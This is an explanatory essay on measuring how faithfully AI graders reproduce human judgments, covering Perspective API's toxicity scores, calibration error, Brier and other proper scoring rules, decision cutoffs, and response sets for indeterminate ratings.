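For a yes/no clause, a developer can read a grader's output as a forecast of the share of people who would say the action breaks the clause. Grader B's 0.7 for the client email is a forecast of 70%. Fidelity then means that the developer can use these forecasts without adjusting them.

The target is still the human proportions, but reading the grader's output as a forecast lets us check it with only one human label per item, whereas measuring the distance between two distributions on each item takes several. We check a weather forecaster the same way, by counting how often it rained on the days given a 70% chance of rain, even though each day happens only once.

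### Perspective API

Developers scored text this way long before they used language models as graders. Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored online comments for "toxicity" since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service and reported that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

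Jigsaw defined the score as the probability that a reader would see the comment as toxic. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". The training labels were also shares of raters. According to a copy of Jigsaw's notes in ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for developers, three to ten raters tagged each comment, and one that six of ten tagged as toxic got the label 0.6.

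A grader trained on the share of people who flag an action may not output scores that match that share. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores don't correspond to any real quantity, partly because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. In such a dataset, comments that score 0.8 can include four toxic ones for each harmless one. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 19 to 1, so comments with the same score would include about four toxic ones for every 19 harmless ones, making about 17% of them toxic.

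The meaning of a score also changed over time and differed between languages. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard test set as toxic. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that a moderator relying on the scores would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Unless German readers object far more often to the same content, the same score can't represent the same share of people in both languages.

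An uncalibrated score can still be useful if someone collects labels to correct it. For the University of Michigan's *H|O|T Speech Metric*, people labelled whether each comment in a sample from social media was hateful, offensive or toxic. The researchers compared these labels with Perspective's scores and fitted a curve that converts scores into the percentage of comments that people would label hateful, offensive or toxic. Such a curve needs refitting whenever the model that produces the scores changes.

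Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says that demand for a standalone service has fallen. Developers who still want to estimate the share of people who would flag something will probably ask a general language model, and they will have to check its estimates themselves.

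### Why calibration is weaker than matching each item

A grader is calibrated if, among the items to which it gives probability p, a fraction p of human labels are flags. The usual measure of how far a grader falls short is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of labels that are flags, and averages the gaps:

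calibration error = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |average score − share of flags|

Grader B gives five different scores, so each action can have its own bin. Grader B's calibration error is then its average gap from the flag shares, 0.08. On average, 80% of raters flag the three actions that Grader A scores 1, and 15% flag the two it scores 0. Grader A's calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.18.

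Grader C gives every action the same score, the average share of people who flag an action. Its calibration error is therefore zero, even though it scores deleting a backup the same as renaming a draft. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated in the same way.

Li and colleagues point out that a grader whose probability equals the human share on every item must be calibrated. But a grader can also be calibrated without matching every share, as grader C is, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. The measured error also depends on how we choose the bins. If we put all five actions in one bin, B's error falls from 0.08 to zero.

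Calibration also holds only for the people who supplied the labels. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A grader calibrated to the whole sample would underestimate the share of that group who would flag a comment.

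### The Brier score

The Brier score detects what is wrong with grader C. It is the average squared difference between the grader's probability and each human rating, where a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, so a lower score is better.

On the client email, B's probability is 0.7. The difference is 0.3 for each of the eight raters who flag the email and 0.7 for each of the two who don't, so the score is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17. With a flag share p and a grader's probability q, this number always splits into two parts:

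expected Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the variance of the human labels, which is 0.16 for the email and which no grader can reduce. The second part is the grader's own squared error, here 0.01. Li and colleagues derive the same split and add a third part for a grader whose number changes from run to run. If a grader gave the shared branch 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its average would be exactly right, but the variation would add 0.04 to its score.

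The grader's own error can be further split into two parts. One is miscalibration, the squared gap between a score and the average flag share of the actions that receive it. The other comes from giving the same score to actions that people flag at different rates. Forecasters call the ability to tell such actions apart "resolution".

| Grader | Brier score | Disagreement among people | Miscalibration | Lost resolution |
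| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.130 | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0 |
| C | 0.248 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.126 |

A developer can remove miscalibration without changing the model. If we replace A's scores of 1 with 0.8 and its scores of 0 with 0.15, A becomes perfectly calibrated and its Brier score drops to 0.147. But no such correction can restore lost resolution. The backup and the shared branch would both get 0.8, because A scored both of them 1.

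The floor of 0.122 matters when comparing results across datasets. Suppose all raters agree that five of 100 actions are violations. A grader that always answered 0.05 would have a Brier score of 0.048, much lower than B's 0.130, though it couldn't identify a single violation. A fairer measure starts with the gap between the floor and the score of a constant answer at the average flag share, then calculates how much of that gap a grader closes. By this measure B closes 94% of the gap, A 54% and C none. Estimating the floor takes more than one rating per item. With single ratings, an evaluator can still rank graders on the same items, but can't tell how close the best one is to perfect.

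A low-resolution score is also ambiguous. A 0.5 may mean that people are split or that the grader lacks the information to predict their views. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) demonstrated this by giving GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and asking it to predict how often each side would come up. When a description contained no useful information, the model predicted equal chances, which would also be the right answer for a die known to be fair.

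Asking a grader how confident it is doesn't resolve the ambiguity. On those uninformative dice, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. On the language-inference items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled with 100 votes each, its confidence averaged above 90, but its predicted shares were about three times as far from the human shares as sampling noise would explain. Lail proposes estimating the grader's ignorance from human labels already collected and sending experts the items where that ignorance is greatest. For the same number of new labels, this removed 83% more error than sending the items with the most total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

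### Proper scoring rules

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. This follows from the formula above, because the second part is zero only when q equals p.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose we used the plain difference between the probability and each rating instead of the squared difference. For the client email, an honest answer of 0.8 would differ from the ratings by 0.32 on average, and an answer of 1 would differ by only 0.20. A grader trained on that score would learn to exaggerate and end up imitating grader A. With squared differences, the average is 0.16 for an answer of 0.8 and 0.20 for an answer of 1, so the honest answer gets the better score.

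The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy against a single rating, is also strictly proper. Like KL divergence, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily and is infinite for grader A on the client email.

### Calibration against majority labels

Evaluators often measure calibration against a gold label instead of individual ratings. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this penalises the best possible forecaster. The common version of calibration error compares the probability a grader gives its most probable label with how often that label matches the majority of raters.

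A grader that outputs the exact human shares, which Baan and colleagues call an oracle, would have 100% accuracy because its most probable label always matches the majority. But it would give the shared branch only 0.6, which the measure counts as underconfidence.

| Grader | Calibration error against the majority | Brier score against individual ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact human shares | 0.18 | 0.122 |
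| A | 0 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.130 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.248 |

The two best forecasters have the worst calibration error, and a developer who tuned B to reduce that error would push it towards A.

Baan and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI and tested it on the SNLI items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. The oracle's calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. RoBERTa's error fell to 0.03, which would normally count as a success.

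They propose three measures that compare the model with people item by item:

- **Distribution calibration error** is the total variation between the model's probabilities and the human shares.
- **Entropy calibration error** is the difference between how evenly the model spreads its probability and how evenly people divide.
- **The ranking calibration score** is the share of items on which the model and people put the labels in the same order of popularity.

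The oracle is perfect on all three. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made the worst errors rarer but reduced the number of items on which the model matched people almost exactly. Samples of 20 human votes came far closer to the full set of 100 than the model did, with or without scaling, although the samples had a small advantage because they were part of the 100.

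For a yes/no clause, the distribution error is the most useful of the three, because the entropy error is the same for 0.2 and 0.8, and the ranking score only shows whether the grader matches the majority.

The paper's title is broader than its argument supports. The problem comes from using the majority label, and calibrating against individual ratings avoids it. Among actions that the oracle scores at 0.6, 60% of ratings are flags, so its calibration error is zero. Baan and colleagues are right that calibration can hide errors on single items, as grader C shows, but their measures need many labels per item, which few datasets have. They also describe the distribution error as a proper scoring rule, which is true when the evaluator knows the human shares. With a single rating per item, it becomes the plain difference between score and rating, which rewards exaggerated scores.

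### Training a grader to forecast

In their work arguing for modelling a whole population's preferences, Li and colleagues train graders with proper scoring rules. The graders read a question and two answers, then write the probability that a random member of the population would prefer the second answer.

Few datasets have enough human ratings per item, so Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied about 110,000 votes in place of people. Before each vote, it received one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or someone who values brevity. The "everyday user" persona had four times the weight of each of the others.

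They compared two ways of training on the same budget of 50,000 votes:

1. **Dense shares.** Collect ten votes on each of 5,000 items and calculate the share that favours the second answer. Train the grader to write that number.
2. **Single ratings.** Collect one vote on each of 50,000 items. Let the grader write a probability, then use reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (probability − vote)². An answer without a readable number gets zero.

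The second method works because the reward is a Brier score reversed so that higher is better. If 80% of the population prefers the second answer, the average reward is highest when the grader writes 0.8, even though each vote is a 0 or a 1. A single vote gives very little information about the share for its item, so the grader has to learn the shares from patterns across similar items.

Li and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 1,000 new items with ten votes each. In the table, squared error compares the grader's probability with the share of those ten votes that flagged the item.

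| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, states a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Temperature scaling of token probabilities | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Trained on dense shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Trained on single ratings, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

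Training on single ratings gave the lowest squared error for both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger variety of items. A further test supports their explanation: with the Brier reward, the grader did worse when trained on 5,000 items with ten votes each than on 50,000 single votes. A logarithmic reward did worse than the Brier reward, possibly because its heavy penalties make training unstable.

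The trained graders were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Before training, Qwen gave the same verdict after a swap 50% of the time when it stated a probability without reasoning. After training with the Brier reward, it did so 90% of the time.

The calibration results are less convincing. Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the baselines on every metric, but on Gemma two baselines had a lower calibration error than their best method. These figures are also weak evidence about forecasting, because Li and colleagues calculated calibration error and the Brier score against majority labels and left out ties, so Baan and colleagues' criticism applies directly. Squared error is the better measure, and it is still high enough to leave room for improvement. An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and the noise in ten votes can account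 for at most 0.025 of that 0.076.

The tests on human data also don't show that the probabilities are calibrated to people. On a set of answers that three people had compared, the Gemma grader trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. In another test, people preferred the older of two Gemma models in 43% of comparisons, and the closest of the graders' estimates was 37%. Because the first result concerns majority verdicts and the second is an average over 900 prompts, neither shows whether seven in ten people agree when the grader outputs 0.7.

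### Choosing a cutoff

Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of cutoff a matter of policy. One way to choose it is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If taking an action that the user objects to is three times as bad as asking a user who wouldn't have minded, then asking is better when 3 × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the share of users who would object. This gives a cutoff of 0.25. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5.

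Guerdan and colleagues define two measures of how well a grader serves such a policy. Decision consistency is the share of items for which the grader's score and the share of people who flag the item fall on the same side of the cutoff. It matters to a developer who blocks or allows individual actions. Estimation bias, or prevalence bias, is the proportion of items that the grader scores at or above the cutoff minus the proportion that people flag at or above that rate. It matters to a developer who reports how often an agent breaks the clause.

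| Grader | Consistency at 0.5 | Consistency at 0.25 | Prevalence bias at 0.5 | Prevalence bias at 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 80% | 0 | −0.20 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 80% | +0.40 | +0.20 |

At a cutoff of 0.25, A and C each make one mistake in five. A lets the agent archive the 200 emails, and C stops it from renaming a draft. Decision consistency counts these mistakes equally, but they aren't equally bad. If an unnecessary question has a loss of 1 and an unwanted action has a loss of 3, A's mistake raises the expected loss by 0.2 compared with the right decision, and C's raises it by 1.

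A developer might instead report the average flag share, with no cutoff. A's average output is 0.60, so it overstates the true figure of 0.54 by six percentage points, even though it has no prevalence bias at a cutoff of 0.5. B and C both match the true average, but C's prevalence estimate at that cutoff is off by 40 points. An evaluator therefore has to say which quantity a reported violation rate refers to.

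In the advice that ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw suggested different Perspective cutoffs for different uses. A site with few moderators might review only comments that score at least 0.9. Social scientists studying harassment could try 0.7 or 0.9, and researchers filtering training data should go as high as 0.9 or 0.95 to limit bias. Jigsaw also warned against fully automated moderation. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers chose cutoffs study by study and often didn't report them.

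### How many people object and how much it matters

The share of raters who flag an action doesn't measure how much harm the action could do. Suppose an agent pays a large invoice without asking, and three raters in ten flag it because a mistake could bankrupt the company. Archiving the emails has the same flag share of 0.3, although it could waste an afternoon at most. Permanently deleting an empty folder could score 1.0, because every rater agrees that it can't be undone. With a cutoff of 0.5, the agent would ask before deleting the folder but pay the invoice without asking.

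The flag share contains some information about seriousness. If people differ in how much they tolerate, more of them will flag a worse breach. But once everyone flags an action, the share can't rise further. Emailing one confidential file to a stranger and emailing the whole client database could both have a flag share of 1.0.

The obvious remedy is to ask raters about seriousness separately. Perspective had a separate attribute for "severe toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists alongside insults and threats. Raters could say whether an action breaks the clause in the example, and then how much harm the action could do. The developer would use the second answer to set the cutoff. If paying the invoice wrongly is 19 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the cutoff falls to 0.05. The agent would then ask if the share of people who flag the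 action is 0.3, since that is well above the cutoff.

A developer also has to know which of the two quantities a score represents, and can't tell from the scale. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a "severity score" for Amazon's content filters that also runs from 0 to 1 but measures how strongly a text matches the filter's criteria. A severity score of 0.8 doesn't mean that eight people in ten would object. A team that replaced Perspective with such a filter and kept its old cutoff would apply a different policy.

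## Letting raters mark more than one answer as reasonable

Six of the ten raters in the example flag the overwriting of the shared branch, but the flag share of 0.6 doesn't show how many of them thought the other answer was also reasonable. The raters had to pick exactly one label, a format known as forced choice, so anyone who found both verdicts defensible still had to choose between them. Gold labels, agreement rates, label distributions and calibration all start from forced choices, so every score described so far has this limitation.

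In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their study of gold labels, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how evaluators collect ratings. They call it "rating indeterminacy" when an item has more than one correct rating because context is missing or the standard is vague. It can arise without any disagreement, even for a single careful rater.

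One proposed remedy is to ask each rater for a response set, meaning all the labels the rater considers reasonable. A grader is then faithful if it accepts each label as reasonable about as often as the raters do.

### How response sets become forced choices

A yes/no clause allows three response sets. A rater may accept only "breach", only "compliance", or both. Guerdan and colleagues write the shares of raters with each set as a list, θ, and the shares who pick each label under forced choice as another list, O. A matrix F connects them:

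O = F θ

F holds the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given label. Most of its entries are fixed, because a rater who accepts only one answer picks that answer. The only unknown is t, the probability that a rater who accepts both picks "breach".

| | Accepts only "breach" | Accepts only "compliance" | Accepts both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks "breach" | 1 | 0 | t |
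| Picks "compliance" | 0 | 1 | 1 − t |

The flag share is therefore the share who accept only "breach", plus t times the share who accept both.

Two different populations can produce the 0.6 for the shared branch. In population 1, each person is sure of one answer, like the raters with four fixed readings of "hard to undo" described earlier. In population 2, most people accept both answers and toss a coin to choose between them, so t is 0.5.

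| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only "breach" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accept only "compliance" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 0.8 |
| Flag share under forced choice | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
| Find "breach" reasonable | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Find "compliance" reasonable | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Guerdan and colleagues call the last two rows together the multi-label vector. Its entries can add up to more than 1, because people who accept both answers count towards both.

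Whether the agent has more reason to stop and ask in population 1 or population 2 depends on what the developer wants. If the agent should stop whenever most people could reasonably read the clause as forbidding the action, the case is stronger in population 2, where everyone finds "breach" reasonable. If it should stop only when many people would consider the action indefensible, the case is stronger in population 1, where 60% reject "compliance", compared with 20% in population 2. The developer can't use the flag share to tell the two populations apart.

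Collecting more forced choices would only measure the 0.6 more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, without further information, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that it has a separate option for every response set a rater might hold. Here, the three response-set shares add up to 1, so two of them have to be estimated, but the two forced-choice shares also add up to 1 and so provide only one independent number.

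Forced choices still put bounds on the share of people who find an answer reasonable. For the shared branch, 60% picked "breach", so the share who find it reasonable could be anything from 60% to 100%. For the renamed draft, which nobody flagged, the share could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, although a high share would require people who find both answers reasonable to pick "compliance" nearly every time. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a forerunner of this work, offers ways to turn partial information about indeterminacy into a range for a model's performance. An evaluator who can't collect more ratings could report such a range.

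The full model also accounts for raters' mistakes. A second matrix, E, gives the probability that a rater who would accept one set of answers after careful thought marks a different set. The equation becomes O = F E θ\*, where θ\* describes the careful answers. If one in ten of the people in population 2 who accept both answers overlooks "breach" and marks only "compliance", the share who mark both falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the flag share falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

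### When a grader breaks ties differently

Forced choice does more damage when people and graders break ties differently. Suppose population 2 judges the shared branch, and a developer has two candidate graders, each run many times. Grader X accepts the same answers as people, but always picks "compliance" when it has to break a tie. Grader Y accepts only "breach" in 60% of runs and only "compliance" in the rest.

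| | People | Grader X | Grader Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only "breach" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Accept only "compliance" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Accept both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flag share under forced choice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Find "breach" reasonable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Find "compliance" reasonable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Y is perfect when judged on forced choices, while X is poor and even gets the majority label wrong. The results reverse when they are judged on response sets. If the agent should stop when at least three quarters of people find "breach" reasonable, only X leads to the right decision.

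Guerdan and colleagues tested this mechanism with 50 simulated graders on 100 simulated items. When people and graders leaned the same way on ties, or when the task was fully specified, all the agreement measures selected graders of similar quality. When people and graders leaned in opposite directions, measures based on a single label per item, such as the match rate and kappa, often selected poor graders. They also proved that two measures can rank graders in opposite orders unless one measure always rises and falls with the other. The proof does not show how often such reversals happen with real graders and raters.

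### Collecting and scoring response sets

The simplest fix is to specify the task fully. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option to yes/no questions and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A "tie" option serves the same purpose in comparisons between two outputs. When there are only two labels, these options collect the same information as asking for response sets.

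The approaches differ when there are more labels. Three labels allow seven response sets and a five-point scale allows 31, far too many to list as separate options. In that case the evaluator asks raters to select every option that could reasonably apply, then scores the grader as follows:

1. Give the grader the same instruction and run it several times on each item.
2. For each label, calculate the share of raters who included it and the share of the grader's runs that included it.
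3. Square the gap between the two shares for each label and add up the squares.
4. Average the result over all items. This is the mean squared error.

On the shared branch in population 2, grader X has an error of zero. Grader Y's error is (1.0 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.32.

A more lenient measure, coverage, checks only whether the grader's single verdict is defensible. The evaluator counts a label as defensible if at least a set share of raters, such as half, marked it reasonable. Only "breach" qualifies in population 1, but both labels qualify in population 2, so either verdict on the branch would pass there. Coverage suits a developer who needs one verdict per action and doesn't mind which defensible reading it follows. But a grader can't fail on an item where every label qualifies, so a high coverage score means little unless many items have only one defensible answer.

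Whoever uses the grader still has to turn its output into decisions. In lguerdan, the GitHub repository for the study's code, Luke Guerdan describes doing this with a cutoff on the share of raters who include a label in their response sets. The cutoffs discussed earlier applied to the share who flag an action. With response sets, a cutoff of 0.5 would mean the agent stops when more than half of raters find "breach" a reasonable verdict, even if few would have chosen it as their only answer.

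A developer with one cutoff in mind could instead tell raters to flag an action when both verdicts seem reasonable. This sets t to 1, so the share of raters who flag an action measures how many people find "breach" reasonable. It takes no extra work, but the labels don't show how many people also find "compliance" reasonable, and a developer who later wanted that number would have to collect new labels.

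### Repairing a dataset of forced choices

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. For these, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting a small extra sample in which raters both pick one answer and mark every answer they consider reasonable. The evaluator uses this sample to estimate how often raters who pick a given answer mark each combination of answers as reasonable, then applies those rates to the whole dataset.

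For a yes/no clause, the most important rate is the probability that a rater who picked "compliance" also finds "breach" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call it β:

share who find "breach" reasonable = flag share + β × (1 − flag share)

In population 1, β is 0. In population 2 it is 1, because everyone who picked "compliance" also accepted "breach".

Suppose the developer collects 100 paired ratings, 20 for each of the five actions, and the ratings match the flag shares exactly. Raters pick "compliance" in 46 of them, and in 14 of those 46 they also mark "breach" as reasonable. The estimate of β is then 14/46, or about 0.30, so the value for the shared branch is 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.72. Sampling error in β alone puts that value between about 0.67 and 0.77.

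That precision is useful for one action, but applying a single rate to every action can produce strange results. The middle column below uses 0.30 for every action. The last column assumes that all 14 ratings came from the three disputed actions, which would make β 14/26, or 0.54, for those actions.

| Action | Flag share | Find "breach" reasonable, one rate for all | Find "breach" reasonable, doubt only on disputed actions |
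| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a backup | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emailing an outside client | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Overwriting a shared code branch | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Archiving 200 old emails | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Renaming a local draft | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Applying one rate to all actions wrongly implies that nearly a third of people think renaming a draft might break the clause. The error wouldn't matter at a cutoff of 0.5, but at 0.25 the agent would stop to ask before renaming any draft.

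Guerdan and colleagues hold the rate β fixed across items so that a small sample is enough, and report that this worked well in their experiments. But assuming that β is fixed is much stronger than assuming that raters break ties in a fixed way. Even if everyone who accepts both answers picks between them with equal probability, β depends on how many people accept both, and this varies from one action to the next. A developer can estimate separate rates for clear and disputed actions, but each estimate then uses fewer ratings.

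When even a small extra sample can't be collected, the guide in lguerdan's repository suggests trying a range of values for β and checking whether the ranking of graders changes. If the same grader comes first throughout, the missing information doesn't affect the choice. As a last resort, the guide recommends comparing forced-choice distributions with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance defined earlier. An August 2025 version of the study favoured KL divergence from the human distribution to the grader's. Both recommend comparing distributions rather than using a match rate or kappa.

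### Testing how well each measure selects a grader

The main experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks included judging whether comments are toxic, whether one sentence follows from another, whether summaries are fluent or factually consistent, and whether chatbot replies make use of a given fact. Each model received two versions of the instructions, one to choose the single best option and the other to choose all options that could reasonably apply. It graded 200 items per task, answering each version ten times per item.

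Guerdan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer selects a grader by a measure of agreement and then uses it. They evaluated the grader's performance in use by decision consistency and prevalence bias, the two measures described earlier. For each agreement measure, they compared the grader it ranked first with the grader that performed best in use.

Graders selected by the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse in use than those selected with response sets. In one comparison in the guide, forced-choice validation ranked the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth. On some tasks, though, the two approaches agreed. On SNLI, for instance, kappa selected the same grader as prevalence bias did when the August version assumed that people's response sets matched their forced choices.

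That version, which tested eight models, also shows how differently models treat ties. The models' estimated values of β for the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. A model at the upper end often accepted "fluent" as a reasonable answer for summaries it called "not fluent" when it had to choose one answer. Selecting a grader for this task by KL divergence picked GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28.

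How much was lost depended on the agreement measure and on how many people accept a second answer. Choosing graders by match rate or chance-corrected agreement led to inferior graders even when β for people was small. Choosing by mean squared error on response sets led to the best graders at every value tested, and estimating β from a small paired sample worked almost as well. The better direction of KL divergence stayed close to the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A developer who finds that few raters accept a second answer can therefore keep using the distributional measures described earlier.

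Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets behind these results, because the datasets contained only forced choices from people. They chose a value of β for each task, used it to convert the forced choices into response sets, and repeated the analysis for a range of values taken from the models' behaviour. The experiments therefore show how much a developer could lose if people's β values resembled the models', but not whether they do.

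The design also favours the proposed measure over ones that compare forced choices, because decision consistency and prevalence bias use the same simulated response sets as the mean squared error. Guerdan and colleagues would reply that response sets are the right target because they let the user of the grader decide how to resolve ties. That is a good argument for a developer who wants an agent to respect every reasonable reading of a clause. A developer who wants to predict which verdict people would give if they had to choose should still aim for the flag share, since the experiments don't show that response sets are better for that purpose.

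Two other choices probably affect the size of the differences. The toxicity task used only comments on which raters had low agreement, where ties are likely to be common. The simulated data also used the same β for every item within a task, so the method that estimates a single β from a small sample was not tested on the variation that caused problems with the renamed draft.

### Whether all raters break ties alike

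The model assumes that raters with the same response set break ties in the same way on a given item and are equally prone to slips. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may fail. For example, a security engineer who is unsure about the shared branch might flag it to be safe, while a programmer who overwrites branches every day might let it pass.

Such differences matter little for one action and one fixed group of raters. If half of the undecided raters always flag and the other half never do, the average t is 0.5 and the equation gives the same flag share as before. The differences become a problem when an evaluator applies the rates to other people. If crowd workers supplied the original labels and security engineers supply the extra sample, the engineers' β is weak evidence about the crowd workers. The extra sample should therefore come from the same pool as the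 original raters.

### The effort of marking several answers

Response sets may take more effort to collect, but the guide suggests they may save time on yes/no questions, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable no longer has to agonise over which to pick. With many options, raters have to consider each one, which may take longer. Guerdan calls for more research on both points. Getting response sets from the grader takes little effort, since the evaluator only has to change the grader's instructions.

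A greater worry is that raters will mark "both" too readily, because it is the safest answer and takes the least thought. If everyone marked "both" on every action, every share would be 1.0 and the ratings would contain no information about the clause. The guide replies that forced choice hides uncertainty without removing it. That is true of real uncertainty, but it doesn't address raters who mark "both" to avoid deciding.

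In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, random mistakes in the response sets hardly changed which graders the mean squared error selected. The guide concludes that even hurried ratings are good enough for ranking graders, though not for measuring a grader's absolute performance. But the simulated graders differed from people at random, in ways unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues note that rankings can reverse when the mistakes move people's answers towards those of a worse grader.

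Overuse of "both" is this kind of mistake. Suppose population 1 judges the shared branch, so that 60% truly accept only "breach" and 40% only "compliance", but half of each group marks "both" out of caution. The share who appear to find "breach" reasonable then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the share for "compliance" from 0.4 to 0.7. A grader that reproduces the true shares has an error of 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13, and so does a grader that marks "both" on everything. If slightly more than half of the raters were this cautious, the second grader would have the lower error, even though it is useless.

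The wording of the question probably affects how often raters mark more than one answer. Some of the study's prompts call for all options that could reasonably apply, and others add that the selection should reflect different plausible interpretations of the criteria. A rater who is certain that overwriting the branch breaks the clause might mark only "breach" under the shorter wording, but "both" under the longer one because a colleague could read the clause differently. The first answer describes the rater's own view, while the second is partly a guess about other people's views. An evaluator should decide which of these the grader is meant to reproduce, and give the raters and the grader the same wording.

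Evaluators can use clear cases to check whether raters overuse "both". The guide advises monitoring raters with attention checks, and an action like deleting the only copy of a client's files could serve as one. A rater who marks "compliance" as reasonable there is either careless or choosing "both" by default, and the evaluator can review that rater's other answers before trusting them.

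## Which human disagreement a grader should reproduce

Better rating forms record disagreement more accurately, but an evaluator still has to decide how much of it the grader should reproduce. Suppose four raters in ten judge that an agent may overwrite the shared branch because they wrongly believe anyone can restore the old version. A grader that outputs 0.6 then reproduces their mistake. If the four know the facts but read "hard to undo" more narrowly, the same 0.6 reflects a real difference in how people understand the clause. Even then, the developer who wrote the clause may think one side has misread it.

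### Splits that persist with more raters and more context

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, such as variation caused by careless answers or unclear guidelines. It counts disagreement as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. These definitions are sensible, but an evaluator can't apply them without knowing why the raters disagreed, and labels alone don't record that.

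Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, argued that evaluations should require models to capture the full distribution of plausible human judgments. Their evidence came from judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five datasets, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

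If disagreement is only noise around a true answer, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair, fitted two models to the rest and checked which better predicted the ten. One model allowed a single bell curve, and the other could use several. One curve was enough for most pairs. On 20% of pairs, though, the second model had another curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and where the models differed, the one with extra curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Some splits were over the meaning of a word, such as whether "swatting" has to be forceful. The dispute over "hard to undo" is also about meaning.

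Raters may also split this way because they fill in missing context differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and swapped one word for a related one. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the changed sentence. The variance of their ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

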